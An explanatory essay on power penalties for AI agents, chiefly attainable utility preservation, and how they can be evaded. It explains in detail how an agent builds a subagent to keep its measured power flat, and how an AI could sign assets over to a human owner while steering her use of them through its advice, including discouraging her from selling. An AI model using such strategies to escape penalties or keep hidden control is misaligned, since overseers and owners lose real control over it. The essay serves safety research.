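# Nominal transfer of power to human principals as a loophole in AI power penalties

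## Power penalties and what it means to hand power over

A power penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI's reward when its measured ability to bring about outcomes grows. It is meant to let a capable system with a slightly wrong goal do its task without accumulating money, machines or computing capacity. Nominal transfer gets around this penalty. The AI acquires the assets, signs them over to its principal (the person or group it acts for) and keeps deciding how the principal uses them.

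The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An *agent* is a system that observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action at each time step. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its action in each state. The *reward* is a number the designers assign to each step to indicate what they want done. The *value* of a policy in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect from following it from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less.

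A delivery robot works in an office building. It earns a reward of 1 when it delivers a parcel and 0 on every other step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. A master key lies on a desk beside the robot, but the caretaker is about to lock it away, so the robot can take it only on the first step. With the key, the robot can cut through the locked offices and deliver on its third step, so that policy has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. Without the key, it has to go round by the corridor and deliver on its seventh step, so the value is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The better policy therefore takes the key, even though the robot gets no reward for having it. The value 0.81 is also the robot's *attainable utility* for the delivery goal, meaning how well it could achieve that goal from its present situation if it did its best.

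### Why designers want to penalize power

Control over resources helps with almost any goal, so an agent has a reason to acquire it whatever its goal is. A key, for example, could help a robot whether its goal was to water the plants or to steal the laptops. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and he expects a sufficiently sophisticated planner to seek money, computing power, infrastructure or social influence wherever they would help it. One of his examples is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI set up between two teams of simulated agents. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them.

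Commercial tasks have the same structure. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, points out that an agent that runs a vending machine or maintains a factory's inventory needs the stock it has and can use more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) imagines a supply-chain system that lines up backup suppliers, prefers to keep its own computing resources and resists shutdown in critical periods, all because doing so makes the supply chain run better.

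Alexander Turner and four colleagues formalized the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured roughly by averaging an agent's attainable utility over many possible reward functions. They prove that in many environments, the best policies for most reward functions tend to lead to states with more power. Philosophers dispute how much such theorems show. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they do not establish that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim but doubts that it predicts much about an agent whose goals are unknown. The case for a penalty can survive these doubts because it needs only the weaker worry that some agents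 on some tasks would acquire too much power, and that designers cannot tell beforehand which ones.

It would be simpler to give a system negative feedback whenever overseers see it grab for resources, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this could backfire. Power-seeking often produces results that earn reward, so punishing only the cases that overseers notice may teach a system to seek power discreetly. A penalty that a program computes from the agent's own abilities doesn't depend on overseers noticing, but it has a similar problem, because the agent can avoid the penalty by seeking any form of power that the computation misses.

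### The penalty in symbols and numbers

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, worked out a penalty of this kind, usually shortened to AUP. They started from a problem of side effects. A robotic factory assistant with a badly written reward might break expensive equipment before its designers could correct it, and the designers cannot list every such accident in advance. So they give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue, and charge it for any change in how well it *could* achieve them:

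$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The agent gets its task reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus λ times the relative change in attainable utility for the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and does its best for goal $i$ from then on, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing for one step. The numerator adds up the changes over all the auxiliary goals, and the denominator puts them on a common scale, since the units of a reward are arbitrary. The designers choose λ, and loosely speaking they should set it higher the more they suspect that the task reward is wrong.

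Suppose the delivery robot now has two auxiliary goals, say spending time on the roof and tidying the workshop. If it does nothing on its first step, the caretaker locks the key away and the robot's attainable utilities are 4 and 6. If it takes the key, both places become easier to reach and the utilities rise to 7 and 8. The changes are 3 and 2, which sum to 5. The total for doing nothing is 10, so the fraction is 0.5. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments of Turner and his co-authors, the penalty for taking the key is 0.335. If no other step on either route changes the two utilities compared with standing still, the route with the key is worth 0.81 − 0.335 = 0.475. The corridor is still worth 0.53, so the robot takes the corridor. With λ = 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.1 and the robot takes the key. Its choice switches at a λ of about 0.56.

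This calculation depends on the caretaker. If the key stayed on the desk, a robot that waited one step could take it on the next, so the formula would give little difference between taking it and waiting, and the penalty would be very small. Turner and his co-authors ran into a version of this problem. Their simplest agent, which compared only one step of acting with one step of waiting, failed a test in which it was supposed to leave its off-switch alone. They fixed this by comparing longer periods of inaction.

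The vertical bars in the formula mean that the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. It covers gains because a robot that is about to be switched off could hide somewhere in the factory, which would raise its attainable utility for almost every goal compared with being off. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding, so the formula has to include gains to penalize power and not just side effects.

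The second choice is the baseline, the situation that the penalty compares with the present one. Using the starting situation would penalize the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be had the agent never acted, a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, to bring the world back to where it would have been. AUP therefore makes a new comparison between acting and not acting at every step, so the delivery robot is penalized once for the key, when it picks it up, and not for holding it afterwards.

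The method has worked in small tests. In simple grid worlds, agents with as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals finished their tasks while avoiding accidents such as pushing a crate permanently into a corner. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, needed only one such goal in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the formula's structure but replace the attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers. Turner has become less hopeful about using the method to restrain very powerful systems. On the podcast AXRP, he predicted that competing firms would keep raising the amount of impact they allow.

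The agent had no one to hand an asset to in either the grids or the Game of Life worlds, so those results are no evidence about nominal transfer. The formula includes only the agent's abilities, not any human's. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Turner about this, since the loss of a broken vase falls on the person who wanted it. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason, because a designer knows what actions a robot can take, while a human's are hard to quantify.

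### The warehouse network

Suppose the owner of a company asks an AI to raise its output. The AI works out that slow deliveries are limiting output. It finds sites, arranges loans, orders machinery and writes the control software for a network of automated warehouses. Once the network is running, the AI transfers the deeds, accounts and passwords to the owner. She now owns a valuable network but has very little idea how to run it. Every Monday she asks the AI where the stock should go, which suppliers to use and what to build next, and she approves what it suggests.

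Whether the AI has given up any power depends on whether one looks at who is registered as the machines' owner, who can physically operate them, or whose aims decide their use. For most property, these are all the same person.

If the AI had kept the passwords, the deeds would have named the owner, but the AI would still have moved every pallet. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model of a similar case, in which a firm's owner chooses how much capacity to delegate to an AI agent but cannot enforce how the agent uses it. The agent divides the capacity between useful services and a task that nobody authorized. The owner loses part of the capacity even though their ownership of the firm is never in question.

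In the warehouse example, the owner has the passwords and only she can start the conveyors, but if she enters whatever the AI recommends, she is operating the machines on the AI's plan. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes an everyday version. Someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, they follow the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone, even though they have held the steering wheel the whole time. Carlsmith counts causing humans to do things and increasing human reliance among the ways an AI system might seek power, and neither requires the system to own anything.

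The reverse is also possible. An AI might drive every forklift in the network and still send the goods exactly where the owner would want them, changing course whenever she changes her mind. It would do nearly all of the physical work but have hardly any say in where the goods go. So whether an AI operates the machines does not settle whose aims they serve.

A *nominal transfer* changes who formally holds an asset but not who decides how it is used. *Genuine relinquishment* makes the asset's use depend on the new holder's aims instead of the AI's. Suppose the owner decides she would rather sell half the warehouses and retire. If the relinquishment was genuine, she sells them, but if the transfer was nominal, the AI fills its Monday recommendations with reasons why this is a bad year to sell, and she keeps them. The influence the AI keeps over the assets is its *retained control*, which comes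 in degrees. For example, the owner might always overrule the AI on wages but never on routing.

An AI under a power penalty can lower its measured power by signing assets over to its principal. If it can still steer what the principal does with them, it keeps much of their use without the penalty for having them. This loophole works only to the extent that the measure leaves out some of the AI's influence, since the AI would still score as powerful if the measure included every effect of its advice on the principal. The principal plays the same role as the subagent in an older loophole, where an agent avoids its penalty by building another agent to act for it.

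A rule against handing assets to people would close the loophole, but it would also remove most of the AI's usefulness. Principals ask for a finished program or a repaired machine because it lets them do more than before. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) even makes increasing human power the AI's objective. People could still come to depend on an AI with that objective, so the paper suggests also making the AI plan as if it might at some point turn into an agent that acts at random or one that works to minimize human power.

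Forbidding the advice works no better than forbidding the handover. *How to Count AIs* observes that people turn to AI agents for the same reason they hire human ones, which is to have important decisions made for them. An owner who received the warehouses but no help running them would have reason to feel cheated. A ban on signing them over could not single out the bad case, because an AI that means to give up control would sign over the same deeds and passwords as one that means to keep it.

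## How an agent escapes a power penalty by building a subagent

The AUP formula measures what one agent could achieve. If that agent builds a *subagent*, a second robot that acts in its place, the formula counts the subagent's abilities only to the extent that the first agent could use them. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) explains how an agent can exploit this.

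### The blue button and the red button

Armstrong's example is a gridworld, a simulated floor divided into squares. Each turn the agent can move one square, speak, do nothing, or handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three loose parts lie just to its west, and it can assemble them into a subagent with the same abilities. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time a robot moves onto a blue button in the east.

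The penalty is based on one auxiliary goal, which is to get a robot onto a red button elsewhere on the map. In the version of AUP that Turner and colleagues tested on the Game of Life, the penalty is λ times the average change in attainable utility across the auxiliary goals. Here there is only one goal, so the penalty is λ times the change for the red button. The agent starts eight turns away. If each turn of travel multiplies the reward by 0.9, its attainable utility for the red button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. One square closer it is about 0.48, and right next to the button it is 0.9.

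Being near the red button represents having power, though pressing it does no harm. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot that lingers there has a small chance of escaping the simulation into the real world.

### Why the penalty stays at zero

AUP uses a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which means that at every turn it compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped its last action. If the agent walks one square toward the red button, its attainable utility is 0.48, against 0.43 if it had stood still, so the penalty is about 0.05λ. If it fits two parts together instead, it is still eight turns from the button, as it would be if it had stood still, so the penalty is zero.

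The agent can assemble the whole subagent this way. It leaves the legs until last and first installs a short program that makes the subagent wait two turns and then do whatever the agent wanted. The wait matters because the formula calculates how soon a robot could be on the red button if the agent did its best to get one there. A subagent that set off at once might reach a nearby button before the agent could, which would raise the agent's attainable utility. With the two-turn wait, the agent's fastest option is still to walk there itself, wherever the button is, so attaching the legs and switching the subagent on incurs no penalty either.

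From then on, the agent does nothing. Its actual behavior matches the do-nothing comparison, so the penalty is zero on every later turn, and the subagent can go anywhere on the map. Armstrong points out in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) that the same move defeats every penalty with this baseline, whatever it measures. Any such penalty is a distance between the actual state and the comparison state, and the two states are identical when the agent always does nothing.

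In an earlier post, *Appendix* (2020), Armstrong describes a world where a robot can become powerful. The agent is in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. Every three squares, an alcove contains a glowing square, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. The red button can only be reached by teleporting, so the agent's attainable utility for the red button rises as it approaches an alcove. It starts two moves from the nearest glowing square. If the penalty is heavy enough and there are no parts for building a subagent, the agent zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a glowing square, and reaches the blue button without gaining the power to teleport, as its designers intended. If there are parts nearby, the agent builds a subagent and then does nothing, while the subagent steps onto a glowing square and teleports to the blue button.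 Armstrong calculates that this plan is better once the walk takes three turns longer than building the subagent.

Armstrong told a reader that the subagent can have exactly the same goal as its maker, reward minus penalty. The penalty still refers to the maker's power, not the subagent's, so the subagent only has to keep the maker's measured power steady, which it can do by helping or hindering the maker as needed.

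### Rollouts and the full inaction baseline

Comparing one turn of acting with one turn of waiting also misses delayed effects unrelated to subagents. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it five turns later, the vase is still whole on the next turn. Designers try to catch such cases with *rollouts*, which run the actual state and the comparison state forward for several turns, with the agent following a fixed reference policy, and compare the attainable utilities along the way.

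Armstrong's agent gets around this by giving the subagent a different program. The subagent keeps the agent's attainable utility at its original level as long as the agent follows the reference policy, and acts without restriction once the agent departs from it. The penalty is zero because the rollouts only cover the case where the agent follows the policy. In reality the agent stands still, so the subagent becomes unrestricted on the first turn when the reference policy would have required something else.

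This method fails if the reference policy is to do nothing, because the agent's real behavior then matches its behavior in the rollouts and the subagent never gets its signal. Armstrong overlooked this in his first version and revised it after a reader pointed out the problem. With these rollouts, the subagent has to keep its maker's attainable utility under control permanently.

One commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* thought that rollouts limited the problem further. Designers could add an auxiliary goal of reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. In a world where nothing else moves, that state would change only if the agent built a subagent that moved around, so the agent would be penalized for building one. Armstrong replied that this penalty has to be larger than the penalty for other ways of getting the task done. Designers set λ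 low enough to permit useful work, and building a subagent with fine control over the measured quantities may be one of the least penalized ways to do that work.

The commenter agreed that an agent could avoid some penalties by building a subagent. An agent that drives a car along a winding road incurs a penalty each time it turns the wheel, because the car would have crashed if it had done nothing. If a subagent drives instead, the original agent does nothing and no longer incurs these penalties.

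The *inaction baseline* replaces the turn-by-turn comparison with one between the present and the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Nothing moves in Armstrong's gridworld unless the agent moves it, so the comparison state is always the starting position and the baseline is always 0.43. Suppose for now that the formula penalizes only gains. It then penalizes the agent whenever the agent is less than eight turns from the red button. The direct route to the blue button passes next to the red one, where the agent's attainable utility would be 0.9, or 0.47 above the baseline. A winding corridor avoids the area but takes 28 turns, so discounting reduces the reward of 1 to 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05.

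A subagent can take the direct route in nine turns. If building it takes five turns, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth 0.23, more than four times its value without the subagent. Building the subagent would be worthwhile even if it took 18 turns. The agent incurs no penalty when the subagent passes the red button, because the agent is still eight turns away. The subagent could step onto the button in one move, but it is programmed so that the agent cannot make it do so.

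In some maps, sending a subagent incurs a smaller penalty than any other plan. The original map has a one-way door just before the blue button, so a robot that has gone through it cannot return to the red button. Without the door, the last stretch of the winding corridor is also fewer than eight turns from the red button, so the agent is penalized even if it takes the long route. If it sends a subagent, it can stay at the start and avoid the penalty entirely.

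Armstrong objects that designers would have to define what counts as a subagent before they could add its attainable utility to the penalty. The subagent might be a brainless machine that only goes straight ahead, or even a boulder that the agent has set rolling past the red button. Working out what the boulder could achieve would mean supposing that it decided to turn south, which makes no sense. But physics determines a programmed robot's path too, so it is hard to say why a robot "could" have turned and a boulder could not.

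The inaction baseline does limit the subagent in one way. Suppose the only direct route runs across the red button. As the subagent approaches, the agent's best way of getting the button pressed is to wait, so its attainable utility rises toward 1 and the penalty rises with it. The subagent therefore has to stay off the button but can go as near as it likes, which means the penalty now restricts pressing the button rather than having the power to press it.

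Armstrong shows the difference with a red button that gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can cross the button without a penalty if it waits there for one extra turn. The agent is penalized for crossing even if it plans to wait the extra turn, because its attainable utility depends on how well it could achieve the red-button goal, regardless of its plans.

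### How much control the agent keeps

A subagent that obeyed every order would not help the agent escape a penalty on gains in power. If the agent could shout "go south!" as the subagent passed the red button, and the subagent obeyed, the agent would be one turn from getting the button pressed. The agent's attainable utility would be 0.9, and it would incur the same penalty as if it had walked there itself. So the agent does better with a subagent it does not fully command. It also does better to fix the subagent's program early and make it hard to change, since being able to reprogram a half-built subagent could also count as power.

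If the formula penalizes losses instead, the agent is better off with an obedient subagent. Armstrong shows this on another map, where the agent starts 15 turns from the red button and its attainable utility is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The subagent has no legs, so the agent has to give up its own legs to let it move. If the subagent is independent and ignores the red button, the agent can no longer get the button pressed and is penalized for the loss of 0.21. If the subagent presses the button, that only helps for a while, because the button gives its reward once and the attainable utility is zero afterward. An obedient subagent avoids both problems because the agent could order it onto the red button at any time. The agent's attainable utility therefore stays up, even if it only ever orders the subagent to go to the blue button.

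AUP penalizes the agent for gaining or losing power, so the subagent must keep the agent's power the same. Suppose the agent starts eight turns from the red button and gives away its only legs. The subagent must then be ready to go to the red button on command and take exactly eight turns to get there. Arriving sooner would increase the agent's power, and arriving later would reduce it. Armstrong compares this to a penalty on the cash in his pocket. He could keep the amount low by spending it, while carrying a bank card so that he could always draw more.

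In the teleporter world, the subagent could disable the agent and promise to teleport it to the red button in two turns if it ever asked. The agent never asks, but the promise keeps the agent's measured power from falling. In Armstrong's most extreme version, the agent is in a box inside its own subagent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. Meanwhile, the subagent can gather as much power as it likes. In a nominal transfer, the human owner takes the subagent's place, although nobody programmed her.

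### Which penalties a subagent defeats

Armstrong generalizes these results by comparing what the agent could achieve with what the agent and subagent could achieve together. Let $\sigma$ stand for the subagent's program, so that if the agent follows policy $\pi$, the subagent follows $\sigma(\pi)$. Let $v(\pi,\pi')$ be how well an auxiliary goal turns out when the agent follows $\pi$ and the subagent follows $\pi'$. The two attainable utilities are then

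$$V_A = \max_{\pi}\, v(\pi,\sigma(\pi)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{A,S} = \max_{\pi,\pi'}\, v(\pi,\pi').$$

$V_A$ is the agent's attainable utility, given how the subagent is programmed to respond. $V_{A,S}$ is the *joint attainable utility*, the utility the pair could attain if both tried to maximize it. It is never lower than $V_A$, because the pair's options include having the subagent follow its program. When the subagent is next to the red button and the agent is at the start, $V_A$ is 0.43 and $V_{A,S}$ is 0.9.

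A penalty on losses therefore still works. If the pair has become weaker than the baseline, the agent alone must be at least as far below it, and the formula already penalizes that. A penalty on gains can fail, because the agent's measured gain can be zero while the pair has gained 0.47. The formula can only limit what the two actually do, since the result of that can't be better for the auxiliary goal than $V_A$. Armstrong notes that, for a low-impact agent, it would have been better to control gains in power and allow losses.

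Penalizing $V_{A,S}$ directly would close the gap, but the designers would first have to identify the subagent, which raises the boulder problem again. That would be easier if the second party were a known person, such as the company's owner.

Two other penalties hold up better than AUP under the full inaction baseline. *Relative reachability*, proposed by Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues, penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder for it to reach, so it penalizes losses of ability. *Twenty billion questions*, an older idea of Armstrong's, compares the expected values of a huge number of variables describing the world with what they would have been if the agent had never acted. It doesn't refer to the agent's abilities, so it counts a change no matter who makes it.

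| Penalty | What it applies to | Can a subagent defeat it under the stepwise baseline? | Can a subagent defeat it under the full inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the world | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | The agent's loss of ability to reach states | Yes | No |
| AUP | Gains and losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals | Yes | Mostly for gains, not for losses |

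The entries for AUP rest on examples that Armstrong worked out by hand, not on experiments with trained agents. With a large set of auxiliary goals, the subagent has to satisfy many constraints at once, and he says only that the agent could "probably" build one that does. He expects it to succeed because a very capable agent has many more options than he could think of. Almost any useful action also incurs some penalty, so the subagent only has to bring the penalty below that of the alternatives, not to zero.

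An agent can also escape the penalty without a subagent. Armstrong's general explanation is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. If the agent in the first map could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could walk straight past the red button without raising its attainable utility, because it couldn't turn toward the button. He compares this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could sail past the Sirens. A subagent just lets the agent choose its restrictions very precisely.

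### Turner's reply: measure the agent's own goal

In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner agreed that an agent could make its measured power differ from its actual power, and he called this the main open problem for impact measures. His answer starts from the reason an agent would want power, which is to achieve its own goal; an auxiliary goal is only a proxy for that.

The auxiliary goal of staying switched on is a good proxy for power, since an agent with more money and machines is usually harder to switch off. But the agent could build a machine that detects when the agent is trying to stay on and then limits it to its original chance of survival. The agent could then gain as much power as it liked for its real goal without changing its measured ability to survive.

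Turner's fix replaces the auxiliary goal with the agent's own task reward $R$. A subagent that kept the agent's ability to earn $R$ low would then also limit the reward the agent built it to earn. The agent actually maximizes $R$ minus a penalty, which can't exceed $R$ because the penalty only subtracts. Turner concludes that keeping the agent's ability to earn $R$ low also keeps its ability to earn the penalized reward low.

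He then made three corrections to the formula:

- The attainable utility $Q_R(s,a)$ includes the reward the agent gets on the current turn, so the formula would penalize it for doing its task. Turner removes that reward and compares only the states that follow.
- The original formula divides by the attainable utility of doing nothing, so the penalty shrinks as the agent becomes more powerful. Turner thinks that raising attainable utility from 0.9 to 0.99 may take far more power than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. He divides instead by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one turn.
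- An agent that works cautiously toward its own goal will often end up less able to achieve it than it could have been. There is no reason to discourage this, so Turner penalizes only gains.

The result is

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\lambda\,\frac{\max\!\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\;0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $s_a$ is the state after action $a$, $s_\varnothing$ is the state after doing nothing, $V_R$ is the agent's attainable utility for its own goal in a state, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over whatever is uncertain. If the denominator is zero because doing nothing is already the best choice, the agent does nothing.

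Turner checked this on the off-switch gridworld that the simplest AUP agent had failed. The agent will be shut off in two turns, before it can reach its goal, unless it disables the switch. With the old formula, it disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was 1 or less. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and brought the only large penalty, about λ, because it ended the level and reduced the agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal to zero. The new formula penalizes the steps leading up to the goal but not reaching it, and the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less.

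So a much smaller λ was enough to make the agent leave the switch alone. But the agent can't finish its task in this level without touching the switch, so the test doesn't distinguish a careful agent from one that never does anything.

### The counterexample from Ofer and Armstrong

A commenter named Ofer noticed that the new formula still compares acting with doing nothing, and Armstrong developed the problem into a counterexample. Once the agent has built a subagent, the agent can do nothing forever and never be penalized again. It only has to keep the penalty low while building the subagent.

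Suppose building a subagent takes five turns without a break, and the finished subagent needs three turns to earn the reward. The agent programs the subagent so that, if it is ready after five turns, it holds the agent back for one turn before starting on the task, and if it is ready after six, it starts at once.

If the agent builds without a break, the subagent is ready after turn five, wastes turn six and earns the reward on turn nine. If the agent pauses once, the subagent is ready after turn six and still earns the reward on turn nine. Pausing and building have equal value, so building on any given turn makes the agent no better able to achieve its goal than doing nothing would, and the numerator of the fraction is zero.

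But if building the subagent is the best plan and a pause wouldn't set the agent back, Turner's denominator is also zero, and his rule then makes the agent do nothing. If a pause set the agent back even slightly, the penalty would return. Even then, the penalty on each turn is at most about λ, so the agent could accept it for the five turns and incur none afterward, however powerful the subagent became.

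Turner listed the counterexample as a problem that remained after all his corrections. At first he expected a better design to solve it, as had happened with earlier objections to AUP, but he later thought it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution. Armstrong had been surprised that the half of AUP that penalizes losses still worked in his subagent examples. He still hoped someone could make the method work for superintelligent systems, but he expected it to fail.

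### Does the penalty leave a useful agent?

Krakovna rejected the own-goal penalty for a different reason, which is that it penalizes an agent for being able to achieve the same goal it is rewarded for, so the reward and the penalty directly oppose each other. She expected that the agent would either pursue its reward as if there were no penalty or do nothing, depending on λ, and credited this point to Rohin Shah, another safety researcher.

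The delivery robot behaves this way. It can take the master key and deliver the parcel on its third step, or go by the corridor and deliver on its seventh. Suppose it already has the key and will deliver on its second step from now, so its state is worth 0.9. The next state is worth 1 if it moves on and 0.9 if it waits, so moving on gains it 0.1. Waiting would lose it 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The penalty is λ × 0.1/0.09, or 1.11λ. The same calculation gives 1.11λ for every step along the best available route except the delivery itself, which incurs no penalty.

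The route with the key has only two penalized steps, and their penalties total about 2.1λ once the later one is discounted. The corridor has six, which total about 4.3λ even though the first is small because the robot is passing up the key. The route with the key is therefore worth 0.81 − 2.1λ, and the corridor is worth 0.53 − 4.3λ. The robot prefers the key to the corridor at every λ, and once λ is above about 0.38 it prefers standing still to both. With the two auxiliary goals, a λ of 0.67 was enough to make it take the corridor. The own-goal penalty can't do this at any λ, because it penalizes a long harmless route more than a short one that gives the robot access to every office.

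Shah also argued that the penalty had worked mostly because of the auxiliary goals. In a predictable world, an agent that follows the best plan for its own goal never becomes better able to achieve that goal than it already expected to be, so in that sense it never gains power. Its ability to achieve *other* goals does change, which is why the auxiliary goals were a good proxy for power, even if a clever agent could game them.

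Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory. An employer could tell a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month but threaten to fire him if he increased the factory's production capacity. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that he understood the instruction only because it named particular things the manager must not do. Even then, he wasn't sure whether it ruled out repairing a broken machine, making people work longer hours or finding better steel that reduces defects.

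The same question comes up for the AI whose owner asked it to raise her company's output. Its warehouse network increases its ability to raise output, but a better network is also what she asked for. A penalty strong enough to stop the AI from gaining that ability would also stop it from improving the network.

Turner replied to Krakovna that he had designed the new penalty for superintelligent systems. He thought such systems might cause harm mainly by seeking power and could game random auxiliary goals. He conceded that his equations did not work as well as he would like.

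Krakovna was less sure that power-seeking would be the main danger, since a disaster can happen without anyone taking over the world. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI to design new viruses, and one of them escapes and causes a pandemic. The own-goal penalty applies to reading biology textbooks, because that makes the AI better at designing viruses, but it doesn't apply to the pandemic, which has no such effect. AUP with random auxiliary goals might at least penalize some of the damage.

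Krakovna proposed a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. The penalty would be useful if the agent chose the first option at some value of the penalty's weight λ, rather than switching directly from takeover to doing nothing as λ increased.

Designers can also keep the older kind of penalty and add other safeguards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, including deference to humans, keeping its off-switch accessible, and low impact, which is measured with an extension of AUP. The objectives are weighted so that a more important one always outweighs the less important ones. Nayebi proves guarantees about whether the system remains open to correction, and these extend to agents that create further agents. They do not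 answer Armstrong's point that AUP can miss power held by a subagent its maker does not fully control.

Turner has since added a warning to his post on the own-goal penalty. He wrote the post as if a reward function specified what an agent wants, which he now considers a serious misconception about how AI systems work. He argues that rewards in training mostly determine how strongly each experience changes the system, and that the system need not end up trying to maximize them. Armstrong's agent builds a subagent because it maximizes its reward minus a penalty. A system trained with such a penalty might never look for that loophole, but it also might not learn to avoid power.

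## Putting a human owner in the subagent's place

The company's owner can play the same role for the warehouse AI as the subagent did for Armstrong's agent. The AI builds the network, the owner receives it, and the penalty still measures only what the AI could do. The warehouses correspond to the subagent's legs, because both are means of acting that the penalized agent goes without and the other party gets. The red button corresponds to an auxiliary goal, some use of the warehouses that the AI isn't pursuing. Suppose that goal is to collect every spare diesel generator in the region under one roof.

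Armstrong's agent must take its steps in the right order, and so must the AI. If the AI held the passwords for even a day, it could spend that day collecting generators, so AUP would penalize the jump in its ability and then penalize the loss at the handover. An AI that planned around the penalty would therefore never hold the network. It would buy the land in the owner's name and have the machines' supplier send the passwords straight to her. It would also sign those contracts early, because while it could still redirect the passwords to itself, that option would count toward its attainable utility. Armstrong's agent fixes its subagent's program early for the same reason.

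Armstrong's agent avoids the stepwise penalty by doing nothing once its subagent is running. The warehouse AI can't do that, because the owner doesn't know how to run the network. It has to give advice every Monday, and the formula compares each recommendation with saying nothing that Monday. The difference can be tiny, because the AI could ask for generators next week with about the same chance of success whether or not it recommends a supplier today. So the AI can decide where every pallet goes and hardly change its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goal.

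An owner who typed in whatever the AI asked for would not help it escape a penalty on gains, and neither would a fully obedient subagent in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The AI escapes the penalty only if she would refuse some requests, and it can still use the network only if she would accept others. Armstrong's agent avoided a penalty on losses by relying on a promise of help that it never used. An owner who tells the AI to ask if it ever needs a truck has made that kind of promise without anyone designing it.

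### What changes when the second party is a person

Armstrong's agent writes the subagent's program, so it can decide what the subagent does in every situation, down to waiting exactly two turns. It can't program the owner and can only influence her. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, divides this ability into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, which means encouraging users to treat the system as a social partner. All of these can fail, since the owner may see through a false sales forecast or trust her brother more than the AI. No AI could count on a person to keep its measured power exactly level, as some of Armstrong's subagents have to do for their maker.

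In other ways, a human owner suits the purpose better than a robot. The AI doesn't have to build her, banks already accept her signature, and she starts the conversation herself every Monday. Armstrong's agent also has to program its subagent to follow some orders and ignore others, while any sensible owner would do this anyway. If the AI asked her to fill her warehouses with generators, she would want to know why and would probably refuse, but she would agree to move stock to the northern depot.

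The owner also has her own aims. This removes Armstrong's difficulty with the boulder, because it makes sense to ask what she could achieve if she decided to open a furniture shop.

But her aims can coincide with an auxiliary goal. Suppose the designers happened to choose opening a furniture shop in the company's name, and she has wanted one for years. With the network she can afford it, so the AI's attainable utility for that goal rises even if it has no influence over her, because it only has to wait. A subagent could avoid this problem by staying off the red button, but the AI could avoid it only by talking her out of the shop. The penalty would therefore give the AI a reason to interfere with her plans.

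The most important difference between an owner and a subagent is that the owner ought to have the power. Designers who worry about subagents could forbid an AI to create powerful new agents, and for many tasks they would lose little. They could also penalize the joint attainable utility, meaning what the AI and the second party could achieve if both tried. If the second party is the owner, this penalizes the AI for handing over anything useful. Even if the AI gave her the passwords and switched itself off for good, it would incur the full penalty, because she could then fill the warehouses with generators.

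In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, Turner (2018) considered measuring what humanity could attain. He thought this would be complicated, and that using the agent's own abilities as a proxy led to better behavior. A commenter agreed that the human version would be bad, because an AI penalized for changing what people can attain "would never help us do anything". Another reader later asked whether the penalty also forbade gains in power for the user, as when an AI invents a better solar cell and makes its owner richer. Turner replied that it did not directly penalize them. AUP needs this exemption to allow useful work, but an agent can exploit it by nominally transferring power to its owner.

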